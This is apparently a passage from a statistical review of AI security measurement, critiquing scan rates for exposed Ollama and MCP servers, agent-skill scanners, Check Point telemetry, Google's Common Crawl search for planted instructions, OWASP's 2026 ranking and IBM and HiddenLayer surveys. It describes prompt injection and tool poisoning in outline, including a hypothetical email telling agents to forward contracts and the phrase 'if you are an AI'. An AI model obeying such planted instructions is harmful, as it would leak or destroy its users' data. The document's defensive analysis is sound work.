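Black Kite helps businesses judge the security of their suppliers. Its *2026 Supply Chain Vulnerability Report* (2026) concentrates on vulnerabilities that can be found from public sources and linked to a particular supplier. If Black Kite judged the AI companies in the same way, an unpatched mail server at a chatbot start-up would count as much as a flaw in the chatbot. The 34.2% figure therefore probably measures vulnerabilities in AI firms' ordinary IT. It almost certainly leaves out prompt injection, which can't be detected from a software version number.

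External scans can also be wrong about ordinary software. Scanners often infer a missing patch from the version number a server reports, but some suppliers fix flaws without changing that number, so patched servers get flagged as vulnerable. Scanners also miss vulnerable machines behind a firewall because they can't reach them.

Showing whether AI companies are worse than others would require running the same test on companies of similar size in other industries. Size matters because one unpatched machine is presumably enough to put a company among the 34.2%, and a company with 500 machines is more likely to have one than a company with five. A critical rating also doesn't mean an attack is likely. Black Kite (2026) said that only 58 of the more than 48,000 CVEs from 2025 posed a genuine, discoverable and exploitable threat to supply chains.

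### AI servers open to the internet

Researchers can also build a list with Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Girnus and colleagues used it from September to mid-December 2025 to look for servers running Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own hardware. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who can reach an exposed server can use its models at the owner's expense.

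Nearly 230,000 servers hosted Ollama at some point in those months, but only about 113,000 answered basic queries the way an Ollama server should. The larger number counts every server seen over more than three months, so it is higher than the number online on any one day. The team also found about 2,500 servers running Chroma, a database that AI applications search for relevant text, and more than 35,000 running ComfyUI, an interface for image generators. They suspect that one cloud provider installs ComfyUI on every AI server it sets up, which would greatly inflate that count.

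None of these numbers is a prevalence figure. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and Shodan can't detect installations that keep this setting. The 113,000 exposed installations would be 11% of the total if there are a million worldwide, but about 1% if there are ten million.

Counts of exposed MCP servers (servers that connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol) vary even more. Girnus and colleagues found 1,467 in late 2025. Padilla cites a May 2026 search on Censys, a service similar to Shodan, that returned about 21,000. Padilla's own search in July drew on eleven sources, kept only servers that responded correctly, and confirmed 640. Compared with the 2025 count, the Censys result could suggest a fourteenfold rise in about half a year, and Padilla's could suggest a fall of more than half, but either comparison would be little evidence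 of how many servers there are.

Padilla ran automated attacks on 414 of the 640 servers and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. Padilla later calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but a server without OAuth may still require a secret key. In the one run where Padilla counted servers whose tools worked without any credentials, the figure was 106 out of 464, or 23%. The 414 also exclude servers that rejected the opening requests, so the best-protected servers were the least likely to be included.

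Three days after that run, 193 of the 464 servers (41.6%) had disappeared. Many were probably experiments. Only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical (22%) had disappeared, so critical servers seem to stay online longer. If so, a scan on a single day will find a higher share of them than exists among all servers launched.

### Orca's 250-fold increase

Orca Security, a cloud security company, can see which software packages its customers have installed. Its *2026 State of AI Security Report* covers more than 1,200 organisations. In the second quarter of 2026, 50.1% of Orca's alerts about vulnerabilities in AI packages concerned a flaw with a public exploit, meaning attack code that anyone can obtain. The share was 0.2% in Orca's 2024 report.

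If each alert stands for one flaw on one machine, a flaw in a popular package produces far more alerts than a flaw in an obscure one. Suppose Orca's customers have 100 known flaws in their AI packages. One flaw is present on 1,000 machines and each of the other 99 on ten machines, which makes 1,990 alerts. None of the flaws has a public exploit until a researcher publishes one for the widespread flaw. The share of alerts with a public exploit then rises from 0% to 50.3%, even though 99 of the 100 flaws still have none.

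Something similar could easily have happened at Orca, because a few packages are very widely used. Of the organisations Orca classes as AI adopters, 82.5% use the machine learning library scikit-learn, and more than half of organisations use langchain-core, a component for building AI agents. In *2026 State of AI Security*, a summary for Orca, Woo (2026) adds that the packages with the most severe flaws are among the most widely deployed. The share of distinct flaws with a public exploit would be a better measure of how far the problem has spread.

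Orca's report at one point describes half of all AI vulnerabilities as "actively exploitable", which doesn't follow from the figure of 50.1% of alerts. But the increase still matters to customers who run an affected package, because attackers no longer have to write the exploit themselves.

Two of Orca's other figures have similar problems. Orca reports that 99.9% of alerts with an available fix remain unpatched. If an alert closes when the customer installs the fix, nearly all open alerts will be unpatched no matter how quickly customers install fixes. Orca also found at least one known vulnerability at 81% of organisations with AI packages, up from 62% in 2024. That share rises as organisations use more packages, even if the packages get no worse. If each package has a 5% chance of containing a known flaw, an organisation with 19 packages has a 62% chance of at least one, and an organisation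 with 32 has an 81% chance.

### Tool servers and agent skills

Researchers can get lists of systems to scan from public registries and marketplaces, often with the source code. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) fetched the code of 14,353 servers listed in the official registry of MCP servers and searched it for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness.

Other researchers scanned agent skills, downloadable packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an AI agent a task. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used code patterns and language models to scan 31,132 skills from two marketplaces. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on skills from the marketplace Skills.sh.

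| Scan | Population | Test | Manual checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers in the official registry | search of source code for patterns | 294 findings and 120 unflagged files | 11.1% with a high-severity finding |
| Padilla | 414 live MCP servers | automated attacks | all 68 reported vulnerabilities | at most 16.4% with a confirmed vulnerability |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 agent skills | code patterns and language models | 200 skills | 26.1% flagged |
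| Holzbauer and colleagues | 27,111 agent skills | five scanners | 18 repositories | 31% flagged by at least one scanner, 0.12% by all five |

Padilla's rate is a maximum because one server may have several of the 68 vulnerabilities.

Other scans of MCP servers cover overlapping populations but report different rates. Hasan and colleagues, whose results Kraishan discusses, found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, identified 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 in six registries, or 1.2%. Girnus and colleagues estimated that 4% to 20% of 19,000 code repositories had exploitable vulnerabilities.

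Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that 7.6% of servers have a high-severity weakness. Most of these have code that accepts network connections too freely, for example from any address or without a login. Without them, the rate falls to about 0.7%, below Li and Gao's. Whether to include them is debatable, since such a server may be harmless behind a firewall, and the source code doesn't show where it runs.

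Prevalence rates also depend on which servers are counted. Kraishan left out 7,290 registry entries because their code was unavailable. Counting them in the denominator would have lowered the uncorrected rate from 11.1% to 7.4%. A rate per server also gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a server with thousands of users, and many listed servers have few or no users. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 projects in six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned, and the median server in Kraishan's scan had one star on GitHub.

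The estimates differ most for tool poisoning, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Kraishan found no cases in 14,353 servers. Li and Gao found suspicious descriptions on 18 of 67,057 servers, or 0.03%. According to Liu and colleagues, Hasan and colleagues found tool poisoning on 5.5% of the servers they studied. Padilla's tests flagged 47 of 414 servers, or 11.4%.

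Kraishan's patterns detect only blatant wording, so they would miss a disguised instruction. Padilla's category is much broader. It includes servers whose list of tools changes between two requests without notice, which can have an innocent cause. Padilla published no error rates for the automated tests. The numbers of servers flagged in each category except authentication add up to 275, but Padilla confirmed and reported only 68 vulnerabilities.

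### Disagreement between scanners

Scanners can produce very different rates even for the same marketplace. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on Skills.sh, which flagged between 3.8% and 27.3% of the skills they scanned. All five scanned a common set of 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, and all five flagged only 33. If the scanners were all meant to detect the same thing, at least one was wrong about each of the 8,369 skills (31% of the set) that some but not all of them flagged, whether or not the skill was malicious.

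Prevalence also depends on the unit being counted. The marketplace's own scanners flagged 19.3% of skills, but 45.9% of code repositories contained at least one flagged skill. A single false alarm is enough to include a repository in the second figure, and a repository with fifty skills has fifty chances of one.

Holzbauer and colleagues then examined 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged as risky. They used a language model to check whether each skill made sense in the software project it came from. For example, a skill that reads passwords looks alarming by itself, but not inside a password manager. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

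This is good evidence that most of the flags were false alarms, but the 0.52% may be too low. Two reviewers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them benign, which is compatible with a true malicious share of up to about 15%. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a harmful skill. Because the check tests for malice, it would also pass an honest developer's skill that contained a dangerous mistake.

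Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* is the source of a widely reported figure on how much AI tools disagree when they look for flaws in ordinary code. Contrast ran three tools on a 50,000-line Java application and got 59 different findings. All three tools reported 3 of these (5%), while 42 were each reported by only one tool. Contrast sells a rival approach that monitors applications while they run, and the post ends by recommending it.

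Contrast's test design made low agreement likely. The three tools each reported between 8 and 36 findings, so all three could agree on at most 8 of 36, or 22%. The application had also been through years of security testing, which had presumably removed the obvious flaws that every tool would catch. Two of the tools were Contrast's own set-ups, both using the same Claude model, and the third was a test version of Anthropic's commercial scanner.

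The published numbers are also inconsistent. The tools returned 36, 8 and 19 findings, a total of 63, but 59 different findings, with three common to all the tools, would require a total of at least 65. Markovic (2026) presents this result from one application as a general finding in the title, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*.

Low agreement also doesn't prove that most findings are false. The two clearest real flaws in Contrast's test came from two of the tools, and the third missed both. Contrast's repeat runs are stronger evidence of unreliability. When it ran its simplest tool three times on the same code, only 6 of about 35 distinct findings appeared every time. Liu and colleagues' language model was much more consistent, giving identical verdicts for 94.5% of skills across three runs. Its task was easier, because it only judged skills that other tests had already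 picked out, while Contrast's tool had to search the whole application.

### Correcting two scans for their errors

Liu and colleagues measured their scanner's error rates and published them. Two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing the scanner's results, and settled on 63 as vulnerable after discussing disagreements. The scanner had flagged 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and 8 of the 137 sound ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 82.5% and its false positive rate 5.8%. Putting these numbers into the correction formula for test errors gives:

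(0.261 − 0.058) ÷ (0.825 − 0.058) = 0.203 ÷ 0.767 = 0.265

The corrected rate is 26.5%, as Liu and colleagues also report. It is close to the raw rate of 26.1% because false alarms add about 4.3 percentage points to the raw rate and misses remove about 4.6.

The two rates are close, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Eight false alarms in 137 sound skills are compatible with a false positive rate of roughly 3% to 11%, which would put the true rate anywhere from 29% down to 21%. The margin of error for sensitivity should be about 9 points, because only the 63 vulnerable skills provide information about it. Liu and colleagues give a margin of 5.3 points, which matches a calculation based on all 200 skills.

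The correction also doesn't determine what should count as a vulnerability. About half of the flagged skills showed only low-severity patterns, such as installing other software without specifying a version, while 5.2% of all skills showed high-severity patterns. When the team ran 25 skills that their scanner had flagged with high confidence, 72% showed exploitable behavior. The 5.2% figure is therefore more useful than the 26.1% figure to a marketplace that wants to remove dangerous skills.

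Kraishan used a simpler correction, checking 42 findings from each of seven classes and multiplying each class's rate by the share of those findings that were real. Only 7 of the 42 command injection findings were real, so that class's rate fell from 1.06% to 0.18%. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for vulnerabilities the scan missed, so Kraishan describes the corrected rates as lower bounds.

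The true share of servers with a high-severity weakness could be several times the corrected 7.6%, because the scanner also missed problems. Kraishan checked 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found a real problem in two of them (1.7%), both of a high-severity kind. The scan covered an average of 19 files per repository, so if the 120 files were typical and the problems were spread evenly, about 27% of repositories would contain at least one missed problem. The problems probably cluster in fewer repositories than that, and two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

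## Records of attacks and incidents

A scan can find a vulnerability that nobody has ever used. Security companies and incident databases instead count events, which can be attempted attacks, successful attacks, or recorded cases of harm.

Suppose a thief emails 1,000 companies a message with hidden instructions that tell any AI agent reading it to forward the recipient's contracts. An agent reads the message at 400 of the companies, and 20 of those agents obey. If only messages that reach an agent count as attempts, the thief has made 400, and 20 succeeded. But only five companies notice the theft and one tells a journalist, so the public record contains one incident. If the thief had emailed only 100 companies, all these counts would have been about 90% lower, but the share of agents that obey such messages would still be 5%.

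### Malicious prompts in Check Point's data

Figures on attempted attacks often come from telemetry, the data that security products send back from customers' systems. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of longer malicious payloads (the parts of prompts that carry the attack) rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts in May. The security company suggests that indirect prompt injection, which reaches an agent through material it reads, is becoming a more practical threat.

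That conclusion is based on the length of the payloads, because attacks hidden in documents or aimed at agents tend to be longer than attacks typed into a chat window. But people also paste very long jailbreaks into chatbots, so some of the detections were probably direct attacks.

The denominator is the number of observed prompts. Check Point's summary of its findings doesn't give that number, the customers the prompts came from, the length threshold for a "longer" payload, or the detector's error rates. It's also unclear from the summary whether the number of detections or their share of prompts rose fivefold. If the share rose fivefold, it was about 0.2% in March. If the number of detections rose fivefold while the total number of prompts doubled, the share rose only 2.5-fold, from about 0.4%.

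A single new customer could produce a trend like this. Suppose the company's products inspected 100 million prompts in March and flagged 200,000 of them, or 0.2%. If a new customer then tested its own agents with 800,000 attack prompts in May, the flagged share would rise to about 1%, even if criminals did nothing differently. That volume is plausible, since Gray Swan's first contest drew more than twice as many attempts in about a month. Check Point may well exclude such tests, but the summary doesn't mention it.

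A change in the detector could have the same effect. Suppose 0.1% of prompts are malicious in both months and the detector catches 90% of them. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 0.19% of all prompts. With a false positive rate of 0.9%, it flags 0.99%, about five times as many. The false positive rate could also rise without any change to the detector. As companies connect agents to documents and code, prompts get longer, and longer prompts contain more harmless phrases that can trigger it.

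The increase may still be real, because a new attack tool or a large criminal campaign could also raise detections fivefold in two months. Check Point could make the trend much more convincing by counting only customers it had in all three months, running the same version of the detector on all the data, and having people check a random sample of flagged prompts from each month.

Check Point Research also reports that "high-risk prompts" doubled from 2% to 4% over the last year, and reached 5.91% in business services. These are prompts that risk exposing an organisation's own sensitive data, for example because an employee pasted a contract into a chatbot, so the figures don't measure attacks.

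### Instructions planted on web pages

Google's security staff searched for text meant to manipulate AI systems that browse the web. They used Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages each, so other researchers can search the same data. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google first used software to search for pages with well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". It then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of the text and whether it was suspiciously out of place on the page. Finally, people reviewed the results. Google needed this filtering because most matches in a simple search were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

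Many of the injections that remained were fairly innocent. Some website owners wanted AI assistants to change their tone as a prank, or to add useful context to a summary. Others promoted their own business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google used the label "malicious" for attempts to steal data and for destructive commands, such as an instruction to delete all files on a user's machine. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks, although in 2025 researchers had published ready-made prompts for stealing data.

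Google doesn't give the number of malicious cases in either month. A 32% increase could easily be chance if 25 cases became 33, but not if 25,000 became 33,000. Google also doesn't say whether the 32% is an increase in the number of cases or in their share of the snapshot. If it is the number, the whole increase could come from a snapshot that grew from 2.2 to 2.9 billion pages. And if Google counted pages instead of websites, one owner could have caused the increase by adding the same hidden text to thousands of pages.

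Common Crawl's selection of websites can change, much as a customer base can. It skips pages behind a login and websites that refuse crawlers, so it contains little social media. A website that starts refusing crawlers disappears from the next snapshot along with any injections on it.

Google's method has one advantage over telemetry because the archive keeps old pages. Google could scan several snapshots, presumably with the same filters each time, which would rule out a changed detector as the cause of the trend. But counts based on a fixed list of phrases can still mislead, because they will rise if more people copy a famous phrase and fall if attackers switch to new wording.

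A planted instruction becomes an attempted attack only when an agent reads it, so a single web page could cause no attacks or millions, depending on how often agents visit it. Google's 32% therefore can't confirm or contradict Check Point's fivefold rise, which began after Google's data ended and concerns prompts instead of web pages.

### OWASP's ranking for 2026

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the most important security risks for software built on language models. Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners who build, attack and defend these systems. This time the project also collected 7,714 records of "incidents", and its classifiers identified 6,639 as detailed enough to sort, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the records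 for one-quarter.

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, and it is first on the final list. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten based on incident records alone.

Prompt injection was not among the ten most common categories, so at least ten others had as many records or more. If each record went into only one category, at most one-eleventh of the 6,639 records, or 603, were about prompt injection. Another 1,075 records were too vague to classify. If enough of those were really prompt injections, the category would have made the top ten.

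The weights alone don't explain how prompt injection stayed first. It ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the records, so a weighted average of its ranks would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote and the records fully agreed on only one entry, sensitive information disclosure (leaks of private data through an AI application). If that entry was second in both, its average would be 2.0 and it would have taken first place. OWASP presumably combined scores instead of ranks, which would let a big enough lead in the vote make up for a low rank in the records.

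Prompt injection therefore ranks first because of the vote, and would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP's press release (2026) accurately describes the list as incorporating research "drawn from thousands of real-world AI security incidents", but a reader could easily conclude from this that prompt injection ranks first because of the incidents.

OWASP gave the records a low weight because the project leaders feared that one noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The security writer Daniel Miessler complained more broadly that the datasets security companies submit for OWASP's lists are highly skewed by what the companies sell and what they train their staff to find. The 2026 records come from public databases instead, but those databases also depend on where people choose to look. In its 2013 list for web applications, OWASP attributed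 the rise of one flaw in its data to the area "being looked at harder".

The word "incidents" is also misleading. According to ReversingLabs, the records came from one database of AI harms and from public vulnerability databases, whose entries need not involve harm. OWASP is therefore comparing practitioners' fears partly with what researchers publish rather than with what goes wrong.

### Why prompt injection has so few records

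OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", arguing that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). Defences can make a large difference, as they did in Anthropic's tests of its browser agent.

Practitioners may also overrate the threat. Prompt injection is the best-known weakness of language models. Much of its fame comes from demonstrations and contests in which attackers get many tries at a target they know well. If few criminals use it, there will be few incidents even among undefended agents. Google's finding that malicious web pages were mostly crude experiments as of February 2026 supports this explanation, at least for the open web.

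A third possibility is that prompt injections happen, or researchers find them, but the databases don't record them under that name. The CVE rules probably exclude many of them. Prompt injection reports at HackerOne have risen sharply, but few may reach public databases, because companies can pay for a report without publishing it. OWASP's classifiers may also have sorted some cases by their consequences. If a hidden instruction makes an agent leak customer data, the record could go under sensitive information disclosure. If it makes the agent delete files, the record could go under "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving an AI system more access or independence than it needs.

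All three explanations can produce the same public count, as these invented numbers show:

| Explanation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Share of successes recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| Few attackers | 10,000 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Poor recording | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 10 |

The first two cases have 1,000 successful attacks each, but they call for different decisions. If companies in the first case dropped their defences and the success rate rose to 10%, there would be 100,000 successful attacks. In the second case, the defences are weak, and the number of successes is low only because few people attack. The third case already has 100,000 successful attacks, and the public knows about ten of them.

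Data on any one of the three middle columns would help distinguish the explanations. Companies could publish how many injection attempts reach their agents, including blocked ones. Testers could replay real attacks on copies of the same agents with the defences on and off. To measure recording, investigators could search the agent logs of a random sample of companies for successful attacks and check how many became public. If OWASP's explanation is right, companies with weak defences should also suffer more successful attacks per attempt than companies with strong ones.

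The low count does not by itself show that defences are good, although Invicti writes that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working". If a low count means that defences are working and a high count means that attacks are common, no count could lower the ranking.

Another problem with OWASP's explanation is that the defence effect should reduce records of successful attacks but may increase records of flaws. Companies that worry about a flaw pay people to look for it, and those people add entries to vulnerability databases. Cross-site scripting, for example, was still the most common weakness type in Trend Micro's list of AI-related CVEs, though developers have fought it for decades. OWASP's data includes both kinds of record, so poor recording seems a better explanation for at least the part that comes from vulnerability databases. It is harder to tell whether strong defences or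 few attackers explain the shortage of recorded harm.

The vote and the records also needn't contradict each other. OWASP's voters were judging which risks matter most, and a rare attack can matter more than a common one if it does much more damage, as a manipulated agent with access to a company's email and payments could. The vote would then be a reasonable guide to priorities, but it wouldn't measure how often prompt injection happens.

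Practitioners rank misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that looks credible, near the bottom, but it ranks near the top in the records. According to Invicti, this is the widest gap on the list. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. OWASP thinks practitioners underestimate it, now that a wrong answer can lead an agent to take a wrong action. That may be right, but false answers also tend to be more visible than stolen data. When a lawyer cites invented cases, the judge and the opposing side can discover it, and the court's decision is often public. Many such cases also involve no attacker, so they don't count as exploited vulnerabilities even when they cause serious harm.

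### How incident databases gather cases

Public databases of AI incidents mostly depend on the news. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts reports from anyone, usually as a link to an article. Editors decide whether the article describes harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and group articles about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles.

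Several things have to happen before an attack on an AI system can appear in either database. Suppose a prompt injection makes a law firm's assistant copy confidential emails to a stranger. The firm has to notice the theft, trace it to the assistant and tell someone outside, and then a journalist has to decide to report it. If half the remaining incidents drop out at each of these four steps, only one in sixteen reaches the news. A chatbot's insult to a customer is much more likely to become public, because the customer can post a screenshot the same day.

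The share of incidents that reaches the news can also change over time. Journalists may cover the first few agents that delete a user's files and ignore the hundredth, so the recorded number could fall while the real number rises. New legal duties to report incidents could make the recorded number jump without any increase in harm.

Databases also differ in which kinds of events they include. A general database of AI incidents could include the break-ins at Mexican government agencies, for example, even though the attackers used Claude as a tool rather than targeting it. Editors must also decide whether to count an attack that hits 500 companies through one shared supplier as one incident or 500.

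Comparing two databases gives a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one database lists 200 incidents for a year, another lists 150, and 50 are in both. The first database contains a third of the incidents in the second. If it also contains a third of all incidents, the total is 600. The two databases together list 300, so half are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching two samples of animals and counting how many appear in both.

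The method assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. That assumption is clearly wrong for databases compiled from the same newspapers. Widely reported incidents end up in both and little-reported ones in neither, so the overlap is large and the estimate of 600 is probably too low. A second source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as insurance claims, would give a better estimate.

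### From a count to a rate

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how risky AI systems are, because the number of incidents also depends on how many systems people use and how much they use them. In this invented example, every incident gets recorded:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| AI agents in use | 1 million | 4 million |
| Tasks per agent per day | 10 | 25 |
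| Incidents per million agents | 100 | 50 |
| Incidents per billion tasks | 27.4 | 5.5 |

The number of incidents doubles, the rate per agent halves, and the rate per task falls by 80%. A newspaper could use correct figures to report that AI incidents had doubled, and a developer could use them to report that its agents had become five times as safe.

The right denominator depends on the decision. A company that wants to give its agents more work needs the number of incidents per task, preferably for tasks like its own, since an attack on an agent that summarises public web pages can do less harm than an attack on one that pays invoices. An insurer that sells one policy per company needs the number of incidents per company. A government agency that has to investigate every incident needs only the total number.

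Incident databases don't record how much AI systems are used, which is needed to calculate a rate of incidents. Developers and cloud providers know how many tasks their own systems carry out, but an agent may combine one company's model with another's software and run on a third company's servers. A rate requires incident counts and usage figures for the same systems over the same period. Dividing all the incidents reported worldwide by one developer's number of users would give a figure with no clear meaning.

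## Surveys of organisations

Companies often keep attacks quiet, so incident databases built from news reports miss them. An anonymous survey can record some of these attacks. In a survey by the AI security company HiddenLayer (2026), 53% of respondents admitted withholding a report of a breach because they feared a backlash.

Survey estimates of how many organisations have had an AI security incident vary widely. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) puts the share at 13%, while HiddenLayer's *Survey of security leaders shows AI adoption is accelerating* (2024) puts it at 77%. A year later, IBM's figure rose to 21%, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), and HiddenLayer's fell to 74% (HiddenLayer, 2024, an announcement that must date from March 2025, despite its dateline).

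| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations that had all had a data breach | an incident on an AI model or application that led to a breach | 13% |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had all had a data breach | an incident on an AI model or application | 21% |
| HiddenLayer, 2024 | 150 IT security and data science leaders | a breach of the organisation's AI | 77% |
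| HiddenLayer, 2025 | 250 IT leaders | an AI breach that the respondent definitely knew about | 74% |

The surveys each cover about a year, so the length of the period explains little of the gap between their figures. Most of the gap must come from differences in who answered, what they counted and how much they knew.

### The organisations behind IBM's 13%

IBM pays for its yearly breach study and analyses the results, while the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the interviews. For the 2025 edition, Ponemon conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations. All 600 had suffered a data breach, whether by attack or accident, between March 2024 and February 2025, because the study's main purpose is to measure what breaches cost. The 13% is therefore about 78 of these 600 breached organisations.

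The 13% is a share of organisations that had a data breach. The share of all organisations with an AI incident is 13% multiplied by the share that had a breach that year, because IBM counts an AI incident only if it led to a breach. If 10% of organisations had a breach, the result is 1.3%, and if 40% did, it is 5.2%. The study can't be used to estimate the share that had a breach because Ponemon recruited only breached organisations.

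The 13% also excludes some organisations that had, or may have had, an AI incident. Another 8% (48 organisations) were unsure whether their breach involved an AI security incident. IBM separately counts incidents with "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval, and 20% of the organisations reported one. Between 20% and 33% therefore reported an AI incident of either kind, depending on how many reported both.

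Finer breakdowns depend on very few cases. Of the organisations that had an incident involving an AI model or application, 17% reported prompt injection, which is about 13 of the surveyed organisations worldwide.

IBM acknowledges that margins of error can't be applied to its sample because the sampling wasn't scientific, and that the sampling frame probably favoured organisations with more mature security programmes. Such organisations may have fewer AI breaches, but they may also notice more of them, so it is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the 13% figure. Nobody tested whether organisations that refused to take part were different. One strength of the study, which most surveys lack, is that Ponemon spoke to about six people per organisation, all of them familiar with the breach.

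### The 97% without access controls

IBM also found that 97% of the organisations with an AI breach, about 76 of the 78, lacked proper access controls for their AI. Only about two considered their controls adequate.

The 97% figure doesn't show that missing controls caused the breaches, because it covers only organisations that had an AI breach. If 97% of organisations without an AI breach also lacked proper controls, there would be no evidence that the controls prevent breaches.

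IBM's 2026 edition allows a rough comparison of breached organisations with and without access controls. Emerging Europe reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls, and that 40% of all breached organisations applied access controls to their AI models and data. If both questions measure the same thing, about 241 of the 602 breached organisations had controls, and 10 of those (4%) had an AI breach. Of the 361 without controls, 116 (32%) had one.

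That large difference could be real, but hindsight probably exaggerates it. A manager whose AI system has been breached has good reason to decide that its controls weren't "proper", while a manager with identical controls and no breach may be satisfied with them.

### From breached organisations to all organisations

The headline of IBM's press release, *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), already omits the fact that the study included only organisations that had been breached.

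HackerOne then repeated the figure in its 2025 report, writing that 13% of organisations had reported an AI-related security incident and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls. A margin note credits IBM for the 97% but not for the 13%. SecurityBrief US covered the report and presented both numbers as HackerOne's findings, without mentioning IBM. Someone who had read about both reports could easily think that two independent studies had found 13%.

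Policy writers also repeated the figure. Digital Watch's *Shadow AI and poor governance fuel growing cyber risks, IBM warns* gives it as 13% "of those surveyed", which is accurate but useful only to readers who know whom Ponemon surveyed.

Other sources changed the meaning of the 97% figure even more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to all organisations that had an AI-related breach in 2025, not just those surveyed, and reports that they had no controls rather than inadequate ones. ThreatCluster's *AI-Related Security Incidents Surge in 2025*, an automated-looking news summary, reports that 97% of organisations had AI-related security incidents. IBM's figure describes about 76 organisations in a sample of 600. IBM's own caption may have contributed to the error, because it joins the two conditions with "and". Read literally, it means that 97% of all organisations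 had an AI-related breach and inadequate controls.

Unlike some sources, Aona's *AI Security Statistics 2026* (2026), a page by a company that sells AI monitoring, gives both denominators correctly and warns that the figures don't estimate prevalence among all enterprises. But it still wrongly says that the 97% had "no" access controls.

Summaries of the 2026 edition are also already making its findings sound broader than they are. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) says "more than 20% of organizations" reported a breach of AI models or applications, and IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) says "roughly one in five organizations", though both pages mention elsewhere that the organisations in the study had been breached. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, and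 *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) both describe the 21% as a share of "all breaches", which sounds like all breaches everywhere.

### The rise from 13% to 21%

The two samples weren't random, and Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, matched on characteristics such as industry and size. If the samples had been random, the increase from about 78 organisations to about 126 would be too large to put down to chance. AI breaches may well have become more common as companies used more AI, but there are at least two other possible explanations for the increase.

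The list of incident types seems to have changed. In 2025, IBM listed supply chain compromise, model inversion (reconstructing a model's training data from its answers), model evasion, prompt injection and data poisoning. In 2026, it added cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads, which about 34 organisations reported (27% of those with an AI breach). If none of the 34 had any other kind of AI incident, and all would have answered "no" to the 2025 questions, the comparable 2026 figure would be 15% instead of 21%. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of them are likely to have reported other types too.

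Organisations may also have become better at recognising AI incidents. If all of the 8% who were unsure in 2025 had experienced one, the 2025 figure would also have been 21%.

Shadow AI incidents rose faster, from 20% to 43%. Between 43% and 64% of the breached organisations in the 2026 study had some kind of AI incident, depending on how much this group overlaps with the 21%. A writer can therefore quote either 21% or 43% from the same interviews, depending on whether they want a small or a large number.

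The 2026 headline also has a denominator problem. IBM reports that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, up 56% on the year before. This concerns attackers who use AI as a tool, not the security of AI systems, but it shows how a growth rate can go wrong. The 56% matches a rise from 16% to 25%, but the 2025 report gives the 16% as a share of all breaches, only 51% of which were malicious. If that description is right, AI-enabled attacks made up about 31% of malicious breaches in 2025 (16 ÷ 51), and the share fell to 25% in 2026. But the 2025 report may have described the figure loosely, and if the 16% was actually a share of malicious breaches, the 56% is correct.

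### HiddenLayer's changing figures

HiddenLayer's 77% came from its first survey. A year later, HiddenLayer announced that 74% of organisations definitely knew they had had an AI breach in 2024, "up from 67%". The earlier 77% appears to combine this 67%, who were certain, with another 10% who thought a breach was likely. HiddenLayer therefore reported a rise of seven points, although the headline figure fell by three. The surveys had 150 and 250 respondents, so even if both samples had been random, a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

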